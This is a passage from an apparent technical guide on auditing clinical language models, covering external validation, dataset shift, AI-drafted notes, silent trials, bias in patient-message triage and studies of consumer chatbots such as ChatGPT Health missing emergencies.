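In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, only some wards used the phrase "will monitor closely", and comparing groups revealed the problem. Suppose instead that nurses on every ward write it for 90% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. On test patients, the phrase model finds 90% of the ill in both groups, and the model that uses the real sign finds 80%. At a second hospital, where nurses write the phrase for only 30% of ill patients, the phrase model finds 30%. At a third, where a template prints the phrase in every note, the model flags everyone. Neither failure would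 show up in test scores from the first hospital, no matter how many patients were tested there.

External validation means testing the finished model on patients from a hospital or period that supplied no training data. Methods for reducing bias also need external validation. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that a method that reduces bias on an internal test set may not do so at an institution with different patients, equipment or routines.

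### What to change in the test

A useful test changes something that the shortcut could depend on.

| Test data | Shortcuts they can expose | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Another hospital | Local phrases, templates and referral habits | Patients, treatment and labels differ too |
| Later years | Old templates and the styles of staff who have left | Labels may have changed meaning |
| Wards left out of training | Stock phrases of particular wards | Different illnesses |
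| The same notes in another template | Headings, separators and standard text | Conversion may lose facts |
| Notes drafted by AI | Dependence on clinicians' usual wording | MIMIC-III has none |

The test patients must not appear in the training data. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) warns that duplicate notes and overlapping patients inflate scores. It recommends reporting the share of test notes that match a training note at every similarity cutoff, so that nobody can pick one that makes the overlap look small.

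A hospital can test across time without a partner by training on older notes and testing on the latest year. Except with nursing notes, a researcher can do the same by training on MIMIC-III patients who are not in MIMIC-IV and testing on MIMIC-IV. In *Lecture 13* of an MIT course, Sontag gives the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes as an example of how labels may change meaning. Measured performance could drop after that switch because the labels changed, even if the model works as well as before.

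Changes over time often affect only some patients. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag looked for outcomes that a model trained on past data no longer predicted as well as possible. Between 2015 and 2020, 9.7% of prediction tasks had such a shift in the whole population, and 93.0% had one in at least one subgroup. The second figure is high partly because the method searched for affected subgroups, and it doesn't show how much accuracy those patients lost. But a steady overall score is weak evidence that a model still works for everyone.

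A classifier's reliance on note templates should be tested separately. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, list section headers, separators and repeated standard text among the cues that models exploit. Their method splits a model's internal signals into thousands of features, uses a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task, and subtracts them during fine-tuning. On MIMIC-IV discharge notes, this predicted death within 30 days better than ordinary fine-tuning did. However, the training and test notes came from the same hospital, so any formatting cues that were useful in training would remain useful in testing. The result is therefore little evidence of how much the method would help with another hospital's templates. An auditor could test that directly by moving the same clinical sentences into a different layout and comparing the scores.

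### Notes drafted by AI scribes

AI scribes draft notes from recorded conversations between patients and clinicians. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 draft sections with the versions clinicians finalized (*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*). The drafts often used everyday expressions, which clinicians replaced with clinical terms. Drafts may therefore contain "short of breath" where a classifier's training notes had "dyspnea". The hospital should test the classifier on whichever version of the notes it will read.

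MIMIC-III predates AI writing tools, so Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added AI-written text to 300 of its records. They then had other language models write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, and a language model scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5. The main model's output scored 0.47 points lower when AI summaries filled half of the record than when copied human text filled the same space.

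The researchers also inserted diagnoses that the records did not contain, worded as possibilities. The main model repeated 24.6% of those that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Standard quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be unsupported, but the model repeated half of those 14.

This study tested summaries, and a classifier could react differently, but the study's design would suit classifiers well. Each altered record had a matched control, with either the same amount of human text or the same AI-rewritten passage minus the false diagnosis. Without such controls, an auditor could mistake the effect of a longer note for the effect of AI writing.

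### A Boston model at Stanford

External tests of note-based models that report results by subgroup are rare. The check on cancer reports, in which the 21-point gap for Pacific Islanders disappeared, comes close because it used patients from other locations. Röösli and colleagues provide a fuller example, although their MIMIC-III model uses measurements instead of notes. They tested it at Stanford, then retrained it there.

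| | Boston | Stanford, same model | Stanford, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.861 | 0.827 | 0.872 |
| AUPRC | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Sensitivity | 25.5% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Precision | 61.8% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

At Stanford the Boston model predicted an average risk of 7.0%, but 10.2% of patients died. This underestimate would explain why it flagged fewer of the patients who died, and recalibration or a lower threshold could correct that. Neither would restore the AUROC, because neither changes how the model ranks patients. The retrained model ranked patients better, so the AUROC probably fell because what the model had learned in Boston fit Stanford's patients less well, not because they were harder to predict.

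Hospitals differ even in how they record measurements. On average, the Boston data had a usable blood pressure for about 43 of the first 48 hours, and the Stanford data for about 20.

The gaps between groups changed as well. In Boston, the model did worse for Medicaid patients than for privately insured patients, whose death rate was almost the same. That gap disappeared at Stanford and came back after retraining. The model's predictions were worse for Black patients than for White patients in all three tests, and the gap was widest after retraining, which had raised the overall AUROC. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the Stanford data included only 354 intensive care stays by Black patients, about 33 of which ended in death.

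### When a better average hides a worse model

Researchers often find that models with higher accuracy at the hospital where they were trained also have higher accuracy at other hospitals. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how averaging can create this pattern, which some take as evidence that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. The invented example below compares two models on 1,000 patients at an outside hospital. Model 1 had the higher accuracy at the training hospital.

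| Patients at the outside hospital | Model 1 correct | Model 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 unlike those at home | 540 (72%) | 570 (76%) |
| 250 like those at home | 240 (96%) | 180 (72%) |
| All 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 750 (75%) |

Model 1 wins the external test even though it is worse for three-quarters of the patients.

The researchers looked for such patients in chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC. Accuracy at home and accuracy in Boston had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a search program to select images that made the correlation as low as possible. The correlation was −0.60 on a set of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, so models that did better at home tended to do worse on that set.

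A program that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, but two checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The researchers selected the images with some of the models and calculated the correlation with others. They also selected images at random, and the correlation stayed strongly positive. General difficulty doesn't explain the result either, because images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero. In a collection of 52,823 online comments, the search also found 25,000 for which the correlation was clearly negative.

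The selected X-rays differed from the rest in patients' sex and race, in some conditions around the lungs, and in the presence of medical devices. A single overall score from an external test would not show these differences. The hospital should compare candidate models within each group at the outside site, including groups found by clustering the notes.

### Detecting and describing a shift

If performance drops, the auditor needs to know what changed in the notes. A basic check, which Sontag teaches, is to train a second classifier to tell old notes from new ones. If this classifier's AUROC is near 0.5 on notes held out from its training, it found no difference between old and new.

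That result can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a new template appears in a share *t* of the new notes and in none of the old ones, and nothing else has changed. The best possible detector then has

AUROC = (1 + t) / 2.

If one clinic writes 10% of the notes and adopts the template for all its patients, the detector's AUROC is 0.55 on all notes, barely above chance, but 1 on that clinic's patients alone. The auditor should therefore run the detector within each ward and patient group as well as on all notes together.

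A high AUROC can also be a false alarm, because the detector may have picked up a harmless change, such as a new footer. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) offer interpretable methods for describing how two datasets differ, including datasets of text. Vaez-Ghaemi, Jia and Agrawal (2026), in *Interpreting Dataset Shift in Clinical Notes*, tested how well such descriptions work for hospital notes. They created artificial shifts between two sets of real notes, so they knew how the sets differed, and developed two ways to score an explanation. Their method, SIReNs, explains a shift by selecting representative notes from each set.

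Some of the shifts were binary, such as more notes mentioning a feature that is either present or absent. Others were continuous, such as a gradual rise in patients' ages. SIReNs recovered obvious binary shifts well but struggled with subtler ones. On continuous shifts, it did far worse than a method given the true answer. A hospital could reasonably use such a tool to notice a new template, but a vague or empty explanation does not show that nothing important has changed.

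### Why a second hospital's data can do harm

When a model fails a test at another hospital, adding that hospital's data to the training set can lower the model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *When More is Less*, using four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels, such as pneumonia. They divided test patients into four groups, ill and healthy at each of two hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), a model trained on both hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy than a model trained on one, even though the added images came from a hospital that supplied half of the test.

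The harm arises because hospitals differ in how common a disease is in their data, and a model can learn to recognize the hospital. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the Boston images and 1.3% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). By Bayes' theorem,

odds of illness = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the findings are in an ill patient than in a healthy one. To reach a risk of 50%, a Boston image needs evidence of strength 14, and an NIH image needs 75. A model that recognizes the source will miss many ill NIH patients whose images would have led to a flag in Boston.

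Networks can easily recognize an image's source. One network identified which of the four collections an image came from 73% of the time using only an 8-by-8-pixel patch at its center, compared with 25% for guessing. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the models used the shortcut.

Part of the harm may come from the threshold. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, which suggests that the models flagged few ill patients to begin with. Adding a hospital where the disease is rarer would lead the models to flag even fewer. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had relatively fewer cases, which fits this explanation. A separate threshold for each hospital might then recover some of the missed patients, if disease rates stay the same as in training.

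Compton and colleagues tried removing healthy patients from one hospital's data until the disease was equally common in both. This improved on the unbalanced model in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had made results worse, but only 33 of those models beat one trained on a single hospital. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data.

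Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, trained a model to detect drug abuse using social history sections from the University of Washington and MIMIC-III. Annotators had marked drug abuse in 41.1% of the Washington notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. The difference came mostly from how each site's notes were sampled, but a model that recognizes Washington's writing style can still use it as evidence of drug abuse.

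Their remedy gives the model the source during training. For a new note, it calculates the risk as if the note came from each source and averages the two:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) × P(z).

If a note would have a 70% risk as a Washington note and a 40% risk as a MIMIC note, and each source supplied half of the training data, the result is 55%.

The researchers then changed how common drug abuse was at each source in the test data. When drug abuse became more common in the MIMIC notes, the adjusted model's AUPRC was up to 0.06 higher than the ordinary model's. When the shift strengthened the original pattern instead, the adjusted model's AUPRC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower. That loss is small enough to accept if nobody knows how the rates will change. But all the test notes came from the same two sources as the training notes, so a developer who pools data still needs notes from a third hospital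 for the external test.

### Running the model silently

A silent trial tests whether a model works in a live system, which old records can't show. The model runs on current patients' records as they arrive, but clinicians don't see its predictions, so it can't affect care. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than building models or testing them in formal clinical studies. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see a major gap in local evidence on performance, equity and safety. McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

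*The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants from images. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

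A silent trial can also expose mistakes in how the developer selected patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of excluding patients based on facts that nobody could know at the time of the prediction. Many death prediction studies use only patients who stayed at least 48 hours, but when a live model scores patients on the first day, nobody knows yet which of them will stay that long.

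The hospital should fix the model and threshold before the trial and log the following for every eligible patient:

| What to log | What a comparison between groups can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether and when the model produced a score | Notes that arrive late or that the software can't read |
| Ward, template and use of an AI scribe | Failures tied to documentation |
| The score and whether it crossed the threshold | Missed patients, false alarms and poor calibration |
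| When staff recognized the problem themselves | Flags that would have come too late to help |
| The outcome and how staff established it | Unequal testing or follow-up |
| Sex, race, language and insurance, including blanks | Patients whom the audit can't assign to a group |

The first row is easy to overlook because the usual measures leave out patients without a score. Suppose the model finds 80% of the ill patients it scores in both group A and group B, but notes arrive in time for 95% of ill patients in group A and 80% in group B. Its sensitivity among all ill patients is then 76% in group A and 64% in group B.

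Small groups make silent trials slow. If a group has one ill patient a week, the hospital needs almost five years to collect the 246 required for a margin of 5 points. Several hospitals could run the same model silently and combine their logs, as long as they also report each site's results separately.

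## What changes when patients write the input or act on the output

After a silent trial, a clinician usually reads a model's predictions before anything happens to the patient. Patients who use a model directly don't have that check, and such use is already common. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

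### Three uses and what carries over from MIMIC

When a patient reads a score or summary that a model made from clinicians' notes, the input is the same kind of text as in MIMIC, so most of the evidence on shortcuts, demographic proxies and label bias applies directly. But a doctor who sees a risk of 5% for someone who looks gray and is short of breath will ignore the score, while the patient may trust it and go home. Patients can correct some errors that a clinician would miss, such as a record of an operation they never had. But they can't notice a missed diagnosis, and they may believe a false diagnosis that a language model has repeated from their records, as sometimes happens in summaries.

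A model may also sort patients' messages by urgency so that staff answer the most urgent first. Hua and colleagues describe one such system, by Zhou and Li, with four labels: self-care, scheduled visit, urgent review by a clinician, and emergency referral. The arithmetic of thresholds and sample sizes still applies, because it doesn't depend on what the text contains. Most of the shortcuts found in hospital notes don't carry over, because patients don't write "comfort measures only" and their messages have no ward template. A classifier might learn instead from spelling, tone or signs that a daughter is writing for her mother. The labels are also weaker than a record of death, because urgency is a judgment by whoever read the earlier messages. If those readers tended to take some patients less seriously, a model would learn to do the same.

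A patient may also ask a chatbot about symptoms. A general-purpose model has not been fitted to one hospital's outcomes, so the habits of Boston nurses are unlikely to cause its failures, but its answers can still change with hints about who the patient is. It also has no fixed threshold for a warning, because it answers in a few paragraphs and the patient decides whether they amount to one.

| | Score or summary from notes | Message sorted by urgency | Chatbot |
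|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the input | Clinicians | The patient | The patient |
| Who acts on the output | The patient | Staff | The patient |
| What carries over from MIMIC | Shortcuts, proxies, label bias, effects of the threshold | Effects of the threshold, sample sizes, edit tests | Sample sizes, edit tests |
| What does not | The clinician's chance to discount an odd score | Specific phrases and measured error rates | Specific phrases, measured error rates, a single threshold |
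| Main danger | False reassurance | An urgent message waits in the queue | The patient stays at home |

Some products combine these uses. According to Mount Sinai, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and users can upload laboratory results and ask for an explanation. It can also draw on medical records in the US, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. A chatbot like this may therefore process a patient's message and a clinician's findings together.

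### Missed patients among 100,000 users

Suppose 100,000 people each send one message to a service that sorts messages by urgency. A minority group makes up 10% of the senders, and 5% of people in both the minority and the majority need urgent care.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Need urgent care | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Flagged as urgent | 4,050 | 300 | 4,350 |
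| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Missed by the model | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Still missed if clinicians catch 80% of these | 90 | 40 | 130 |

The overall sensitivity of 87% is close to the majority's 90%, but the minority accounts for 31% of the missed patients. Clinician review prevents most of the harm in both groups, but an urgent patient in the minority is still four times as likely to be missed as one in the majority (40% against 10% before review, 8% against 2% after).

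To catch these patients, clinicians have to read the messages the model did not flag. If the model also flags 5% of the people who don't need urgent care, 90,900 unflagged messages remain. Only one in 140 of them is urgent, and few people stay alert while reading so many messages that aren't.

It is also optimistic to assume that clinicians catch 80% of the misses in both groups. A message that is hard for a model may also be hard for a nurse, perhaps because the patient wrote in a second language. If clinicians caught 80% of the misses in the majority but 50% in the minority, 90 majority patients and 100 minority patients would still be missed, even though the majority is nine times larger.

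A hospital without time to read every unflagged message could start with those from the group where the model performs worst. About 22 of every 1,000 unflagged messages from the minority are urgent, compared with five or six from the majority. This only works if the hospital knows which group each patient belongs to.

When people use a chatbot at home, nobody reviews its answers, so all 650 cases stay missed unless the patients decide to seek care.

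### Typos, tone and gender in patients' messages

Patients' writing varies in ways that have nothing to do with their illness. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change a model's advice. They took 61 questions from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions tied to one sex, and edited each question in nine ways. Some edits changed or removed the patient's gender. Others made the language more uncertain or more dramatic, or added typos, exclamation marks or extra spaces.

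GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the messages. The researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or something similar. They also reran the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred without any edits. The table shows the remaining increases in advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

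| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The right-hand column matters most to a hospital that sorts messages, because it covers patients who needed more care than the model advised. It is based on fewer messages than the middle column, because clinicians had supplied the correct answer for only 60% to 80% of the cases.

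Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The researchers then removed every gender marker, had each model guess the patient's gender, and found gaps between the patients it labeled as women and those it labeled as men. As with race in nursing notes, the text still contained information about gender after the explicit words were removed.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested models on 1,333 exam-style and skin cases, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient, and found that diagnostic accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every edit. On written cases, it fell by 8.0 points with capital letters, 7.0 with typos and 8.5 with gender removed. These drops are suspiciously similar, because the effects would probably differ more if the models were reacting to each style separately. Something common to all the edited versions may explain part of the loss.

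The simulation has weak points. Llama-3-8B both rewrote the messages for tone and classified the answers, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Extra spaces and typos were used to imitate the writing of people with limited English or little experience with computers, whose real messages differ in many other ways. The researchers describe the result as general brittleness and do not claim that any one edit reliably shifts advice in one direction. All four models are also old by now.

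### The same illness in the patient's own words

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) changed much more of the text. They had a language model retell each of 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice, in the voice of a patient under financial and work strain, and in a voice shaped by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automatic check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact, and three physicians who reviewed 100 cases found no facts missing or altered.

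Twelve open models, none larger than 24 billion parameters, then answered the exam questions. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the patient under strain and 53.1% for the cultural voice. All 12 models did worse on both patient voices than on the clinician's, and the gap was no smaller for the larger models.

In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, denies having hallucinations. Given the clinical version, eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis. In the cultural version, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. They seem to have treated the denial as a symptom, as a model that only counts words might.

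The patients' versions were also more than twice as long, and most contained extra details such as a home remedy. Neither length nor added detail explained the gap. In 84 cases the financial-strain version happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower. But the researchers generated the patients' versions with more randomness than the clinical ones, and they acknowledge that they can't yet separate the effect of voice from the effect of that setting. The voices are also artificial, so the 10-point gap doesn't estimate the gap in any real community.

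Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite worked better. For the 11 models that could do this, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points.

The rewrites contained invented facts, so a hospital that rewrites patients' messages in the same way for a MIMIC-trained classifier risks giving it false information. About a third of those made from patients' accounts stated a numerical age that the patient had not given, typically off by eight years. Between a fifth and a third included a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account. A classifier would treat an invented blood pressure like a measured one, so the hospital should at least reject any number that is not in the original message.

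### Dialect, literacy and languages other than English

Evidence on real dialects comes mostly from outside medicine. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that all of them favored standard American English, even when users wrote in African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) points to a possible cause. Developers train chatbots partly with reward models, which score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the paper found these models about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on mainstream English. Neither result shows that chatbots give worse medical advice to people who write in dialect, since a model that favors one variety can still recognize a heart attack described in another.

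*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) includes questions about health. A model translated these questions literally into African American Vernacular English, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", and the researchers reviewed every translated part before the test. As the title indicates, the conclusion about a group can depend on whether the cue is dialect or something else. An audit that only changes names may therefore reveal little about how well a model works for patients whose writing signals their group through dialect.

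Two studies tested models in other languages. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) paired invented Japanese users with symptom descriptions and had a commercial model choose one of ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Less random settings made the model's answers more consistent, but it still underestimated symptoms that call for urgent care. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 cases in Chinese. A test in one language can find dangerous errors, but it can't show whether speakers of that language fare worse than others. To compare two languages, the hospital needs the same cases in both, with a bilingual clinician to confirm that they are equally urgent.

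Literacy also affects whether patients can use the output. Hua and colleagues cite a national survey in which 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic or lower. Even a correct answer may not help a patient who can't find the sentence that says what to do.

### ChatGPT Health and its missed emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of a consumer product. The researchers tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch, when it ran on GPT-5 mini with reasoning turned on. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks by family or friends. The model had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the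 emergency department now.

Among the cases with one correct level, it did best on the semi-urgent ones, where 93% of its answers were correct. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and gave too low a level in 33 of 64 emergency answers (52%).

The 64 emergency answers covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the model missed none of 128. The 52% miss rate therefore describes two illnesses that become dangerous as they progress, and a hospital shouldn't apply it to emergencies in general.

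Adding test results and examination findings, as a patient might by uploading records, raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, largely by reducing advice to make needless visits. But the share of emergencies missed rose from 47% to 56%, though chance could explain that difference. In the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the case contained only his account, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests are not evidence against a risk of suicide, so the model had used irrelevant findings as a sign of safety.

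Patients also report other people's opinions more often than clinicians do in their notes. In borderline cases, a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious increased the share of answers that changed, from 3% to 13%. The study's results on race are largely inconclusive. The model gave too low a level to 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, but the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for White patients.

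### A dispute about the answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected that the original instructions forced a single choice and forbade questions, which isn't how people use chatbots. They tested six newer models on the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often these models assigned too low a level to the four emergency cases.

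| Wording of the case | Model must choose a level | Model answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | 21% | 50% |

Every miss in the bottom right cell was advice to see a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also classified all the free answers, and they often classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician rated the two such answers in a sample as safe. The physician also doubted that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department.

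The reply shows convincingly that the original rate is not a stable property of current chatbots, but it doesn't show that their advice is safe for everyone. Of the free answers, 60% made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or notice. That is sensible advice for a person who owns a ketone meter, understands the instruction and can get to a hospital. For someone without these, the same answer may amount to advice to stay at home. Two groups could therefore receive identical advice and have different outcomes, and neither study followed patients through to their outcomes.

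### Results on newer models

Hua and colleagues tested how models respond when patients reveal their symptoms in stages. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for missing information, advise self-care, recommend an ordinary visit or recommend urgent care. Eleven models responded at 269 stages from 123 cases, first without instructions and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do.

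| Model | Missed urgent care, no instruction | Missed urgent care, with instruction | Unneeded care advised, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 14.6% |

GPT-5.5 missed few urgent cases but sent more than half of the other patients to a clinician, while Gemini Pro missed more urgent cases but sent fewer of the others. Setting a threshold involves the same trade-off. GPT-5.5 missed five of the 51 urgent stages (9.8%), but with so small a sample, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%.

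The models did worst when they had too little information and should have responded with a question. They did so in 19% of these cases without the instruction and 34% with it. Patients who describe their symptoms briefly or vaguely most need that question, so the failure rate could well differ between groups. The benchmark includes too little information about patients to test this. GPT-5.5 also helped build the cases and classified every answer, including its own, though two reviewers agreed with 95% and 85% of its classifications in a sample.

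*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three recent models on questions about breathing problems. It examined 50 high-risk answers from each model and found that the triage level was too low in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence each time, so a service that sent only low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of these errors.

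### What people do with the advice

A correct answer helps only if the patient acts on it. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 600 adults in Germany. Each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

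The trial took place in March 2024, so the ChatGPT result may not hold for current models. The participants weren't ill, and they read a finished answer without being able to ask questions. Conversation might help, but it also gives people new ways to make mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite studies in which real users left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice, and evidence that patients follow a chatbot's medical advice whatever its quality. A hospital can't predict how accurate its patients' decisions will be from the model's accuracy alone.

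Tan, Thompson and colleagues at Google (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, found clearer benefits in a less dangerous task. They randomly assigned US adults with an upcoming doctor's visit to a plain chatbot or to one that guided them through preparation step by step. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In surveys after the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the guided chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians judged 67.2% of the guided sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones, and rated safety high in both groups.

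The study had no group without a chatbot, so it shows the value of guidance more than that of chatbots. It included only English speakers with an Android phone and excluded people who were pregnant or had a known mental disorder. Of the 5,960 people who enrolled, 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis. Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same sessions, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice in any group.

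A chatbot's advice can change a patient's visit to the doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment with a chatbot in the appointment system of a large public hospital in Sichuan. The researchers expected that safety training, which makes models cautious about drugs, would make patients arrive less inclined toward medication and more inclined toward tests. If so, doctors would hear the model's bias as the patient's own preference and might not question it.

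### What the model is compared with

Without a chatbot, many people would get no advice. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which found that questions about personal symptoms were more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

In the example of 100,000 users, suppose that people in both groups would recognize half of their urgent conditions without the service. Then 2,250 people in the majority and 250 in the minority would miss theirs. If everyone followed the model instead, 450 and 200 would. Both groups would benefit, although the gap between the shares of urgent conditions recognized would grow from zero to 30 percentage points. Withholding the service for the sake of equality would harm 50 people in the minority as well as 1,800 in the majority. But if people in the minority would recognize 70%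 of their urgent conditions without the service, only 150 would miss theirs, and following the model would raise that number by 50. The hospital therefore needs to know what share of urgent conditions each group would recognize without the model.

On average, laypeople are only slightly less accurate at triage than language models. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, reports that laypeople made 47% to 62% of triage decisions correctly and language models 58% to 76%. These ranges are for overall accuracy, so they don't show how many urgent cases each group would miss. The review neither recommends nor discourages such tools in general.

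Professionals make mistakes too. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the triage levels that nurses and two AI models assigned to about 1,500 children with those that physicians assigned. Nurses matched the physicians for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. Because the physicians' levels counted as correct, the comparison could not detect any bias in their judgment. There are reasons to suspect bias in human decisions. For example, among patients whom emergency departments send home, Black patients are tested less often. A model that misses more patients in one group than in others may still miss fewer patients in that group than the staff it replaces, and a hospital can only find out by measuring both on the same patients.

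Combining a clinician with a model may not be the safest option, because the clinician may defer to the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on skin cases with a model's help, without knowing beforehand that some of its answers were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. A tool built for professionals may be more cautious. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested OpenEvidence, which physicians use, on triage and found that its errors tended toward more care.

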